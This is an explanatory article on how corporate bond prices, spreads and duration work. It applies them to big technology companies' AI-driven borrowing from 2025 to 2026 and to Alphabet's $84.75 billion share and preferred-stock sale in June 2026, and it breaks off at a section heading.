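# How the bond market reacted to Alphabet's $85 billion share sale and the technology megadeals of June 2026

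## How to read a fall in corporate bond prices

A corporate bond is a loan to a company that investors can buy and sell among themselves. In June 2026, bonds of companies that spend heavily on artificial intelligence lost value. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just arranged to raise $84.75 billion by selling shares, partly to pay for AI infrastructure (Alphabet, *Prospectus Supplement*, 2026). SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, raised $86 billion in a record stock listing and sold $25 billion of bonds days later (Fortune, 2026). Money from shareholders ordinarily makes lenders safer, because the company never has to pay it back, so bondholders had some reason to expect a gain. Yet technology bonds fell behind the rest of the market, and MUFG's *Key Drivers of the Widening in Big Tech USD Credit* (2026) lists the scale of AI spending and the volume of new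 borrowing among the reasons.

### What a company owes its bondholders

A company that issues a bond promises to pay fixed interest (the coupon) and to repay the principal on a set date. A $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon pays $50 a year and then $1,000 at the end. Someone who keeps the bond can never collect more than that, however well the company does. The bond's price may rise above $1,000, but it returns to $1,000 by the repayment date. Many contracts also let the company repay early. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026), which covers sterling bonds it sold in February, allows the company to redeem each series at face value from a certain date onward.

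A bondholder can, however, lose the whole investment. Suppose an investor lends $100 to each of 100 companies and earns 0.75% a year more than on government bonds, or $75 a year in total. If one company fails and repays 40 cents on the dollar, the investor loses $60, most of the year's extra income. However well the other 99 companies do, their success doesn't make up for that loss. Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* explains that debt investors don't need spectacular returns, only confidence that they will get their principal and interest.

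When a company fails, its lenders are repaid before its owners. Lenders with a claim on particular assets take the value of those assets first. Holders of senior unsecured bonds, the kind Alphabet sells, come next, followed by holders of subordinated debt, then preferred shareholders. Ordinary shareholders get what is left. Bonds and preferred stock also differ while the company is healthy. A company that misses a bond payment is in default, but Alphabet pays preferred dividends only when its board declares them, and unpaid dividends accumulate.

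Alphabet's bonds are debts of the parent company, but most of the business sits in subsidiaries such as Google, whose creditors have first claim on the subsidiaries' assets. Alphabet reported that those subsidiaries had no long-term debt and only about $2.5 billion of finance leases at the end of 2025. But the company had also signed leases, mainly for data centers, with about $58.5 billion of payments that had not yet begun. Part of that sum will also become finance lease obligations.

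Lenders are paid before shareholders, so a share sale should help them. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $20 billion. Its assets can lose 80% of their value before lenders lose anything. If it sells $10 billion of new shares and keeps the cash, its assets can lose almost 82%. If its debts were $80 billion instead, the same sale would raise that limit from 20% to 27%. New equity therefore helps the lenders of a heavily indebted company much more than the lenders of one that was already very safe.

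It also protects them only while the money or something of equal value stays in the company. The contract behind Alphabet's February bonds does not require the company to maintain any financial ratio, limit its further borrowing, or stop it from paying dividends and buying back shares. Lenders therefore have to judge what Alphabet's managers will choose to do. *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor confidence* (Reuters, in The Financial Express, 2026) described concern about these missing protections alongside strong demand for the bonds.

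### Yield, spread and duration

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at today's price if the company makes every payment on time. Because the payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield. Investors split the yield into two parts, the yield on a government bond of similar maturity and the spread. Gillum's *AI's New Frontier* defines the spread as the additional compensation above Treasury securities, which are US government bonds. Investors measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

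SpaceX's ten-year bond illustrates the split between government yield and spread. GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* gives its coupon as 5.875% and its issue price on June 23 as $99.83 per $100, which works out to a yield of about 5.90%. MUFG puts the spread at 140 basis points, which leaves a government yield of about 4.50%. The Treasury Market Practices Group's *Chart Pack* (2026) shows the ten-year Treasury at 4.51% on the evening of June 22. Few corporate bonds mature on the same day as a government bond, so the comparison needs a yield curve. U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains that the department fits one to the prices of recently auctioned securities and reads off a yield at each standard maturity.

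How far the price moves when the yield changes depends on the bond's duration, roughly the percentage that the price falls when the yield rises by one percentage point. For small changes:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield in percentage points

If the spread on a bond with a duration of 7 widens by 5 basis points and government yields don't change, the bond's yield rises by 0.05 percentage points. Its price then falls by about 7 × 0.05 = 0.35%, or $3.50 per $1,000.

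The rule comes from discounting. Today's value of a payment due in *t* years is its amount divided by (1 + yield)^*t*, so a rise in yield reduces the value of the most distant payments by the largest percentage. A nine-year bond with a 5% annual coupon, trading at face value, has a duration of about 7.1. A thirty-year bond on the same terms has a duration of about 15.4, so a 5 basis point rise in yield lowers its price by 0.77%. The rule slightly overstates the loss when the rise in yield is large. If the nine-year bond's yield rises from 5% to 6%, the rule gives a loss of $71 per $1,000, while the full calculation gives $68.

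### A fall with no change in credit risk

The formula treats a rise in yield the same way whether it happens because investors trust the company less or because interest rates have risen across the economy. This can cause trouble, as it did in June 2026.

On Friday, June 5, the US government reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May. Traders raised their bets on an interest rate increase by the Federal Reserve, and Treasury yields rose at every maturity from two to thirty years, according to Newsquawk's *TREASURY WRAP*. YCharts' *7 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) shows that the seven-year yield rose from 4.32% to 4.41% that day. A corporate bond with a duration of 7 and an unchanged spread therefore lost about 0.63%, or $6.30 per $1,000, nearly twice the loss from the 5 basis point widening above. Buyers were also due to receive Alphabet's new preferred stock that day, so anyone who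 watched only the price of Alphabet's bonds that week could easily have blamed the share sale for a loss caused by the jobs report.

Changes in government yields can also hide a credit reaction. The three-year Treasury yield fell from 4.22% to 4.09% between June 23 and June 26, the days after SpaceX sold its bonds, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 3-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The price of a three-year corporate bond whose spread widened by the same 13 basis points over those days would have barely changed.

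Interest rates did not all move alike in June. The monthly changes below come from Briefing.com's *Bond Market Update* (2026). The last column applies the duration rule to a Treasury trading at face value.

| Maturity | Change in yield on June 5 (basis points) | Change in yield over June (basis points) | Approximate effect of the month's change on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +11.7 | +13 | −0.25% |
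| 5 years | +9.5 | +4 | −0.18% |
| 10 years | +6.7 | −3 | +0.24% |
| 30 years | +3.0 | −9 | +1.40% |

Over June, changes in Treasury yields lowered the prices of short bonds and raised those of long ones. If a thirty-year corporate bond ended the month at a lower price, its spread must have widened.

Over longer periods, rising government yields can account for nearly all of a fall in corporate bond prices. In the monthly averages of FRED's *Reference Tables Interest Rates*, the yield on top-rated corporate bonds rose from 5.52% in June to 6.06% in November, while the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 4.47% to 4.97%. The rise in the Treasury yield accounts for 50 of the 54 basis points added to the corporate yield. The comparison is rough because the corporate average covers bonds with maturities longer than ten years. Still, holders of those bonds took a sizeable loss that had very little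 to do with the borrowers.

Another way to try to remove the effect of government yields is to compare two companies' bonds. In July GlobalCapital did this for SpaceX, whose longest bonds had fallen by up to 10% in four weeks. Amazon's thirty- and forty-year bonds, which faced the same Treasury market, had lost only about two percentage points, so GlobalCapital concluded that Treasuries could not be the main cause. That is probably right, but the comparison is imperfect because Amazon's bonds had been sold only two weeks earlier and missed half of the period. A credit reaction has to be measured in spreads, which avoid this problem because each one already excludes that day's government yield.

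### What investors want a spread for

Part of the spread covers the loss investors expect from default, which is the chance of default in a given year multiplied by the share of the loan that lenders would lose. If the chance is 0.1% and lenders would lose 60% of the loan, the expected loss is 0.06% a year, so the company would pay a spread of 6 basis points if investors cared only about that loss.

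Investors want compensation for uncertainty as well as for the average loss from default, because nobody knows the true chance of default and defaults tend to cluster in bad years. That uncertainty is large for AI borrowers. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* treats future demand for AI infrastructure as the central question for lenders, and notes that SpaceX has no record of operating through a full debt cycle.

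Corporate bonds are also harder to sell than Treasuries. An owner who needs cash quickly may have to accept a low price, so investors ask for a higher yield when they buy.

Bond prices can also fall because investors have to absorb new supply. Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry, and a fund close to its limit will buy more only at a higher yield. MUFG lists these limits among the causes of wider technology spreads, along with investors selling old bonds to raise cash for new ones. Mawer's *Hey Google, how much can I borrow* (2026) argues that the market as a whole is big enough, but that very large deals are a danger when they come close together and compete for the same buyers. On this view, even an excellent borrower pays a higher yield for a while. Bond Vigilantes' *Big Beautiful Bonds*, a fund manager's blog post, accordingly presents the wider spreads as a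 buying opportunity.

The market quotes only the total spread, so analysts have to infer its parts. For the highest-rated companies, the part that reflects default risk is probably small. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) calls default risk at most of the big technology companies extremely remote and says that other factors typically drive the spreads of such borrowers. A wider spread on Alphabet's bonds is therefore evidence that investors want more compensation for holding them, but it does not show on its own that they think Alphabet is more likely to default.

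### Ratings, new bond sales and default swaps

Credit ratings are opinions from agencies such as Moody's and S&P on whether a company will pay its debts when due. Bonds rated BBB- or Baa3 and above count as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds must keep to that range. S&P rates Alphabet AA+, the same as the US government, and SpaceX BBB+, according to GlobalCapital. In July, S&P cut Oracle, the software and data center company, to BBB-, one step above "junk". Agencies rarely change ratings, while spreads move daily, so ratings don't help much in judging a reaction that took days or weeks.

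Sales of new bonds give a more immediate reading of demand through the order book, which is the total amount investors ask to buy. Neuberger Berman reports that SpaceX set out to borrow $20 billion, received nearly $89 billion of orders and borrowed $25 billion. Large order books overstate demand because investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. Oracle received a record $129 billion of orders for a $25 billion bond sale in February, but five months later the cost of insuring its debt was at an all-time high.

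The new-issue concession is the extra yield that a new bond offers over the same company's existing bonds. Gillum puts it at about 12 basis points on average for the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), compared with about 2.5 for the market as a whole. A concession can lower the prices of existing bonds, because their holders have a reason to sell them and buy the new ones until the yields match. If the yield on existing bonds with a duration of 7 rose by the full 12 basis points, their price would fall by 0.84%, or $8.40 per $1,000, without any news about the company's financial health.

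A credit default swap is a form of insurance in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. On July 21 the premium for five years of cover on Oracle was 203 basis points, or $203,000 a year for $10 million of debt. A year earlier it was 38, according to GlobalCapital. A new bond sale doesn't add to the supply of swaps, so when swap premiums rise together with spreads, the cause is less likely to be just a glut of bonds. But MUFG reports that investors now buy Oracle swaps to hedge against AI borrowing in general. Enough of that buying can raise the premium even if nobody has changed their mind about Oracle.

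Spreads on all corporate bonds can also widen together when investors become more cautious about companies in general. The usual way to check for this is to compare an industry's average spread with that of the whole market. On July 17, according to MUFG, the average spread was 83 basis points for investment-grade technology bonds in dollars and 76 for the whole investment-grade market. The two spreads had largely moved together until technology companies began to borrow more, according to Gillum, so even a gap of 7 basis points is worth explaining.

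## How big technology companies came to depend on borrowing, September 2025 to May 2026

Until recently the largest technology companies had little need to sell bonds. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. As a group, the five had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies. They paid for most of their investment out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before capital spending. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment, and free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after it. Oracle was the exception, with about $96 billion of long-term debt by November 2025.

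The five companies' combined operating cash flow grew from $262.5 billion in 2020 to $602.8 billion in 2025, according to Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026). But capital spending took a larger share of it every year. From 2020 to 2024 the companies sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year. In 2025 they sold $121 billion, according to Bank of America figures that Tracy (2026) reported for Reuters.

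That total includes a $27 billion transaction from October, according to *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025). The size and month match those of a private debt deal for Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana. Its inclusion probably explains why The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026) gives only $93 billion for bonds sold in the ordinary investment-grade market, about 6% of everything sold there that year. By either count, borrowing had at least tripled.

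Most of the borrowing came within eight weeks. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on September 24, 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion on October 30. Alphabet raised $17.5 billion and €6.5 billion in early November. Amazon sold $15 billion on November 17, in its first bond sale since 2022, while Microsoft sold none.

The hyperscalers borrowed despite holding about $350 billion in cash and liquid investments, according to a JPMorgan estimate in November. Data centers take years to build, and BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) points out that most of the new bonds ran for more than five years, which secured funding for the whole construction period. The article also describes borrowing that stays mostly off the companies' balance sheets. A separate company, often a joint venture, borrows the money and builds the data center. The hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and signs a long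 lease, and the rent repays the lenders.

### The first scare

In September 2025 the average spread on hyperscaler bonds was 50 basis points. By mid-November it was 78, the highest since President Trump's tariffs shook markets in April, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). On a bond with a duration of 7, a widening of 28 basis points lowers the price by about 2% if government yields don't change.

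Oracle's bonds did worse. Their spread widened by 48 basis points, and the premium for insuring the company's debt more than doubled, Quartz reported. An index of Oracle's older bonds fell almost 5% from mid-September, while US high-grade technology bonds overall fell about 1%.

Amazon's sale on November 17 showed how sensitive buyers had become to price. Banks usually open a bond sale by suggesting a generous spread, then collect orders and lower the spread in steps until some investors drop out. Amazon's 40-year bonds started at about 115 basis points over Treasuries and tightened to about 85, according to Particle.news' *Amazon’s $12 Billion Bond Comeback Draws $80 Billion in Orders*. Orders reached about $80 billion, but Quartz reported that buyers withdrew 40% of them after seeing the final pricing, twice the usual drop. Hoffman and Laniyan put the drop at around 50% in *US IG Wrap*.

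Even the larger figure leaves $40 billion of orders for $15 billion of bonds. Amazon's new bonds also held their value, with spreads by Friday of that week between 2 basis points tighter and 4 wider than at issue. One banker told Hoffman and Laniyan that investors could be picky because they expected Amazon to return to the bond market the following year, which it did in March.

The glut of bonds pushed up spreads across the big technology companies, but investors were also distinguishing strong borrowers from weak ones. Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, blamed the glut and saw no weakness in the companies. That explanation fits Amazon fairly well but not Oracle. Alphabet sold almost as many dollar bonds that autumn as Oracle did, yet The DESK's *BofA* (2025) lists it with Amazon and Microsoft as the companies whose spreads moved least. Those three could still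 pay for their capital spending from operating cash flow. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative, and much of its expected growth depended on a contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that Oracle said would bring in $300 billion over five years.

### Oracle sells shares to reassure its lenders

By January 2026 Oracle's debt had been trading like junk bonds for weeks. On Sunday, February 1, the company announced that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shareholders. Some $5 billion would come from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and must turn into ordinary shares on a set date. Up to $20 billion more would come from an at-the-market program, which sells new shares gradually at market prices. Oracle would borrow the rest through a single bond sale and did not expect to sell any more debt in 2026. Some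 bond investors had been bracing for $40 billion to $60 billion of new debt.

The bond sale followed on Monday and drew the record $129 billion of orders. Oracle's banks first suggested 225 basis points over Treasuries for the 40-year bonds and were able to cut that to 195. According to GlobalCapital, the bonds priced 5 to 15 basis points below fair value, so buyers accepted a lower yield than Oracle's existing bonds implied, the reverse of a new-issue concession. A measure of Oracle's credit risk fell by the most since April 2021, while the company's shares fell 2.7%.

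Oracle's new equity had helped lenders, as new equity usually does, which makes its plan the nearest precedent for Alphabet's share sale four months later. But Oracle had far more debt than cash and had paired the shares with a limit on borrowing, so the comparison is loose. It's impossible to say whether the shares or the limit pleased bondholders more.

Oracle had to pay more to borrow in February 2026 than in September 2025, which partly explains the record orders for its bonds. Its 40-year bonds in September paid 137 basis points over Treasuries, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). The spread in February was 58 basis points higher, which cost Oracle an extra $5.8 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed.

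### The record sales of 2026

Other companies followed quickly. The table lists the main sales up to the end of May. Order figures are the highest reported, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Borrower | Amount | Orders | Orders ÷ amount | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2 | Oracle | $25bn | $129bn | 5.2 | 40-year: 195 bp over Treasuries |
| Feb 9 | Alphabet | $20bn | $103bn | 5.2 | 40-year: 95 bp over Treasuries |
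| Feb 10 | Alphabet | £5.5bn | £30bn | 5.5 | 100-year: 120 bp over UK government bonds |
| Feb 10 | Alphabet | CHF 3.055bn | – | – | 25-year coupon: 1.8675% |
| Mar 10–11 | Amazon | $37bn and €14.5bn | $158bn equivalent | 2.9 | – |
| Apr 30 | Meta | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | Higher spreads than in October on nearly all parts |
| May 5 | Alphabet | €9bn | €25.2bn | 2.8 | Average concession: 8.8 bp |
| May 5 | Alphabet | C$8.5bn | C$20bn | 2.4 | – |
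| May 15 | Alphabet | ¥576.5bn | – | – | 10-year coupon: 3.189% |

In February, Alphabet sold almost $32 billion of bonds in two days. It raised $20 billion in dollars, more than the $15 billion it had expected. Mawer puts the spreads at 27 to 95 basis points, well below Oracle's. The lowest spread on Oracle's fixed-rate bonds was as high as the highest on Alphabet's.

A £1 billion bond that Alphabet will repay in 2126 drew the most attention. According to Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026), no company had sold a 100-year bond since the French utility EDF in 2021, and no technology company had since Motorola in 1997. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* reported that investors ordered more than £5.75 billion of the bond when its expected size was £750 million. Insurers and pension funds were keen buyers because they have payments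 to make decades from now.

Semafor reported that the 100-year bond was priced at a spread of 120 basis points over gilts (British government bonds), while City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears* gives 70 over the 30-year gilt. Britain has no 100-year gilt, so the spread depends on which shorter gilt is used for comparison.

Lending for a century sounds far riskier than lending for 30 years, and there is an obvious worry about what Alphabet will be by then. But the price is not much more sensitive to a change in yield. The bond pays a coupon of 6.125%, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026) records. For a bond trading at face value with annual interest, the duration is

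(1 − (1 + yield)^−years) ÷ yield

At a yield of 6.125%, this gives about 16.3 for 100 years and 13.6 for 30. At that yield, £100 due in 2126 is worth about 26 pence today. The buyer is paying almost entirely for the interest, and most of the value of that interest comes from the first few decades.

In March Amazon raised the equivalent of $53.8 billion in a bond sale, beating a record that the telephone company Verizon had held since 2013. The day before, war in the Middle East had shut the US market for new bonds. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) puts Amazon's borrowings after the sale at $122 billion, up from $58 billion at the end of October. Amazon had spent the preceding years paying down debt from the 2010s, but it now planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 and an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

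### Why they borrowed abroad

Alphabet sold bonds in six currencies between February and May. The individual sales add up to about $52 billion, though Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) put the total close to $60 billion. The sterling, Swiss franc and Canadian dollar sales were the largest by any company in those markets. The yen sale was the largest by a foreign company, beating Berkshire Hathaway's in 2019, according to Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026).

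The companies looked beyond dollar investors mainly because funds limit how much they lend to any one company, and dollar investors already held a lot of these companies' bonds. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the share of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate bonds rose from 2.2% to 4.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Funds that track the index have to buy more as that share rises, but other funds can stop buying. An insurer in Tokyo or a pension fund in Toronto that holds no Alphabet bonds can still lend Alphabet up to its full limit. Reuters' *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026) also reports that the companies wanted a wider pool of investors and feared saturating the US market.

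Japanese investors were eager for higher yields, a Tokyo fund manager said in a report that Quartz (2026) cites. Alphabet's ten-year yen bond offered them 3.189%, when a comparable Japanese government bond paid about 2.71%.

Low foreign interest rates were less attractive than they look. Alphabet's Swiss franc bonds due in 2029 carry a coupon of 0.427%, while its dollar bonds due the same year carry 3.7%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). If Alphabet converted the francs to dollars and fixed the exchange rate for repayment in advance, the cost of that contract would cancel most of the difference. If it pays the interest from its Swiss earnings, it doesn't need the contract. A person who spoke to 9fin about the February sales named exchange-rate risk and a wider range of investors among Alphabet's likely motives.

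### Was demand tiring before June?

By late April there was talk that investors were tiring of big technology companies' bonds. When Meta sold $25 billion of bonds on April 30, it paid higher spreads on nearly all six parts of the sale than it had in October. Orders peaked at $96 billion, down from around $125 billion in October, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Meta's shares had their worst fall in six months that day because shareholders doubted that its AI spending would earn enough.

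The fall in orders looks smaller relative to the size of each sale. Meta received orders worth 4.2 times the amount it borrowed in October and 3.8 times in April. The average for US high-grade sales in 2026 was about four times, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*. Demand for Meta's April sale was therefore close to average, and the higher spreads are better evidence of investors' reluctance than the order book.

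The reaction to Alphabet's euro bonds in May was similarly mild. Orders stood at more than €25.2 billion while the banks were offering a concession of around 40 basis points, according to *Alphabet’s euro bond offering sees strong demand* (Rakhrai, 2026). Orders fell to about €18.3 billion once the average concession had shrunk to 8.8 basis points. The concession on Alphabet's previous euro deal was 7.8, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Treasury & Risk. An extra basis point costs €100,000 a year on €1 billion, which Alphabet would hardly notice. But spreads were also wider than in November at the same maturities, so even one of the world's highest-rated companies was paying a little more each time it returned to the market.

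Investors also had to keep revising their estimates of how much borrowing was coming. In November, Bank of America forecast about $100 billion of hyperscaler bond sales in 2026. It later forecast $140 billion, then raised that to $175 billion in March. The sales in the table alone total roughly $156 billion, with more than seven months of the year left. By June, Morgan Stanley expected over $400 billion. A fund manager who had planned around the earlier forecasts would have had good reason to leave room in the portfolio for later sales.

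### Capital spending catches up with cash flow

The forecasts for borrowing rose because the spending plans did. In November 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft looked set to spend more than $400 billion on data centers in 2026. By February their plans for all capital spending came to about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the plans at $695 billion to $725 billion at the end of April, compared with $416 billion spent in 2025. The increase since February somewhat overstates how much the companies changed their plans, because Microsoft's first figure for the calendar year, $190 billion, replaced an outside estimate of at least $140 billion. Alphabet and Meta together added $15 billion to their plans.

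JPMorgan predicted in November that the hyperscalers would generate roughly $725 billion of operating cash flow in 2026. Spending at the top of the April range, which excludes Oracle, would use up all of it. Goldman Sachs estimated that capital spending of $667 billion, the average analyst forecast, would use about 92% of operating cash flow, a larger share than during the dot-com boom, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*.

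The research group Epoch AI reached a similar result by fitting growth rates to the five companies' quarterly accounts from mid-2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%. At those rates, the share of cash flow going into capital spending grows by a factor of about 1.38 each year (1.70 ÷ 1.23), so a group that spends 72% of its cash flow one year would spend almost all of it the next. In Epoch AI's extrapolation, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies could cut their spending if money ran short, but none had announced a cut.

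The companies in the group differ widely. The first four rows below use the rounded amounts in Om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026). Oracle's row combines GlobalCapital's cash flow figures with the percentage in The Next Web (2026).

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share of cash flow spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | First quarter of 2026 | $32bn | $20bn | 63% |
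| Microsoft | First quarter of 2026 | $47bn | $31bn | 66% |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2026 | $46bn | $36bn | 78% |
| Amazon | Year to March 2026 | $148bn | $147bn | 99% |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | $32bn | $56bn | 174% |

Four years earlier Oracle had spent 47%. Amazon's free cash flow had dropped from $26 billion to $1.2 billion in twelve months. Alphabet still had $10 billion left over in the quarter, but that was 38% less than a year before, and the company planned to spend faster during the rest of the year.

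A company in this position can draw down its cash, borrow more or sell shares. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues doubted that selling shares would be quick or cheap enough, because AI stock prices were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. But Oracle sold shares in February, when its lenders were already nervous. Alphabet, by contrast, could still borrow in any market it chose when it sold shares in June.

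## What Alphabet sold in June 2026 and what it did for its lenders

On Monday, June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced plans to raise $80 billion from shareholders, one of the largest equity deals of all time, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026). Investors asked for more than the company was offering, and the next day Alphabet (2026) increased the total to $84.75 billion. It expected to receive $44.75 billion within the week and might later raise up to the remaining $40 billion by selling shares gradually.

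| | Proposed June 1 | Priced June 2 | With the banks' extra purchases | When Alphabet gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $15bn | $18bn | $20.7bn | June 4 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $15bn | $16.75bn | $19.25bn | June 5 |
| Ordinary shares for Berkshire Hathaway | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | June 4 |
| **Raised at once** | **$40bn** | **$44.75bn** | **$49.95bn** | |
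| At-the-market program | up to $40bn | up to $40bn | up to $40bn | From the third quarter, if at all |
| **Total** | **$80bn** | **$84.75bn** | **$89.95bn** | |

The extra purchases come from over-allotment options. Banks running a share sale often sell about 15% more than the announced amount. If the price then falls, they buy the extra shares back in the market, which supports the price. If the price holds up, they buy them from the company at the offer price less their fee. Alphabet's banks used their options in full, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). The calculations below start from the better-known $84.75 billion and give the larger figure where the difference matters.

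### Ordinary shares, including Berkshire's

Alphabet sold equal numbers of Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Class C shares, which have none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a third class with ten votes a share, and in April they held about 52.7% of all votes. They kept control after the sale, so what Alphabet does with its cash, which its lenders try to predict, still depends largely on the two of them.

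The public paid $355.20 for each Class A share, 1.8% less than that day's closing price of $361.85. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, bought shares directly from Alphabet in a private placement for $351.81 each. Alphabet had announced that price a day before it set the public one. Berkshire had been building a position in Alphabet since the third quarter of 2025.

For lenders, no outside funding is safer than money raised by selling ordinary shares, because Alphabet's board can stop paying dividends on those shares at any time.

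Shareholders were less pleased. Class A shares were down 2.7% before the market opened on June 2, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Alphabet Stock Slides on $80 Billion AI Funding Plan* (2026). They closed about 11% below their record high of May 18, although most of that decline came before the announcement. MarketBeat's *Alphabet's $80 Billion Offering* (2026) puts the dilution from the original $80 billion plan at roughly 1.8%. But dilution alone doesn't make a share worth less if the new shares are sold at a fair price, because each existing share is then a claim on a smaller fraction of a company with more cash. The discount, the prospect of many more shares on the market and doubts about how Alphabet would spend the money are likelier reasons for the fall.

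### Preferred stock that turns into ordinary shares

Alphabet sold the preferred stock in $50 units, each representing one-twentieth of a preferred share with a face value of $1,000. The dividend is 6.25% a year, which comes to about $1.05 billion on $16.75 billion of stock, or $1.20 billion including the banks' extra purchases. Alphabet's dollar bonds due in 2029 have a 3.7% coupon. The preferred stock pays more because its owners take the risk that the share price will fall and give up part of any gain.

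Around May 15, 2029, each preferred share turns into ordinary shares. The number depends on the average share price over 20 trading days shortly before that date. For the series that converts into Class A shares, the rule is:

- below about $355, the holder gets 2.8160 shares;
- between about $355 and $444, the holder gets $1,000 worth of shares;
- above about $444, the holder gets 2.2520 shares.

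The table compares this with $1,000 spent on Class A shares at the offer price.

| Class A price in spring 2029 | Shares received per $1,000 of preferred stock | Value of those shares | Value of $1,000 invested in ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2.8160 | $704 | $704 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000 | $1,126 |
| $600 | 2.2520 | $1,351 | $1,689 |

Preferred dividends add about $184 per $1,000 by the conversion date. Ignoring the small dividend on ordinary shares, the preferred stock is therefore the better investment at $250 and $400 and the worse one at $600.

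Alphabet doesn't repay the $1,000 in cash at any of these prices. This is better for its lenders than an ordinary convertible bond, which the company has to repay if its share price doesn't rise enough. A low share price often means the business is in trouble, which is when bondholders least want it to pay out cash.

Alphabet can also pay the preferred dividend in new shares instead of cash, within limits. If it misses six quarterly dividends, the preferred shareholders may elect two directors. While it owes them dividends, Alphabet generally can't pay dividends on its ordinary shares or buy them back. That restriction also benefits bondholders, whose own contracts contain nothing like it. But it would matter only if Alphabet were already short of cash or had chosen to stop paying the preferred dividend.

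Alphabet immediately spent part of the money on options called capped calls, which pay it if its share price is high enough when the preferred stock converts. The payoff offsets some of the dilution, up to a Class A share price of $532.67, 50% above the offer price. The options cost $439.7 million for the first series of preferred stock, and the prospectus that Alphabet (2026) filed for the second gives the same figure. The total is about $880 million, or 5% of what the preferred stock raised. The options mainly benefit shareholders. Alphabet may choose to take any payoff in cash, but lenders can't count on a payoff.

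### The $40 billion program and employees' taxes

Under the at-the-market program, Alphabet can tell its banks each day the most stock to sell and the lowest price to accept, and the banks sell what they can at market prices. They earn a commission of up to 0.5%, which would be at most $200 million on the full $40 billion. Alphabet expected to agree not to start selling until it had announced its second-quarter results or 60 days had passed, whichever came first. It has to report at least once a quarter what it has sold.

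Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion of the proceeds to pay its employees' 2026 tax bills on their stock awards. The company pays staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares after a set period of work, and employees owe income tax when the shares arrive.

Suppose an employee is due 100 shares worth $350 each and owes tax at 40%. Alphabet hands over 60 shares, holds back the other 40, and pays the $14,000 of tax from its own cash. In effect, it buys 40 shares from the employee. Under the new arrangement, Alphabet still does all of this, but it also sells 40 new shares in the market for $14,000. The sale replaces the cash it spent on the tax, and Alphabet issues 100 new shares instead of 60.

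At Alphabet's scale, that means the company keeps $30 billion of cash it would otherwise have paid out. None of it is new money for data centers, because it only replaces cash spent on tax payments. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore treats $50 billion of the original $80 billion as the amount that matters to investors.

Morningstar's figure is a sensible measure of new money for AI, but I would not use it to measure the help to lenders.

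A completed program would leave Alphabet with $30 billion more cash at the end of the year than the old practice would, which matters to its lenders. But nobody has promised to buy the shares, and if the price slumped, Alphabet might stop selling just when its lenders most wanted it to have the cash. The company also described the tax arrangement as lasting "for a period of time", so it may not continue beyond 2026.

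The remaining $10 billion or so of the program has no specific purpose.

### How much spending the money covers

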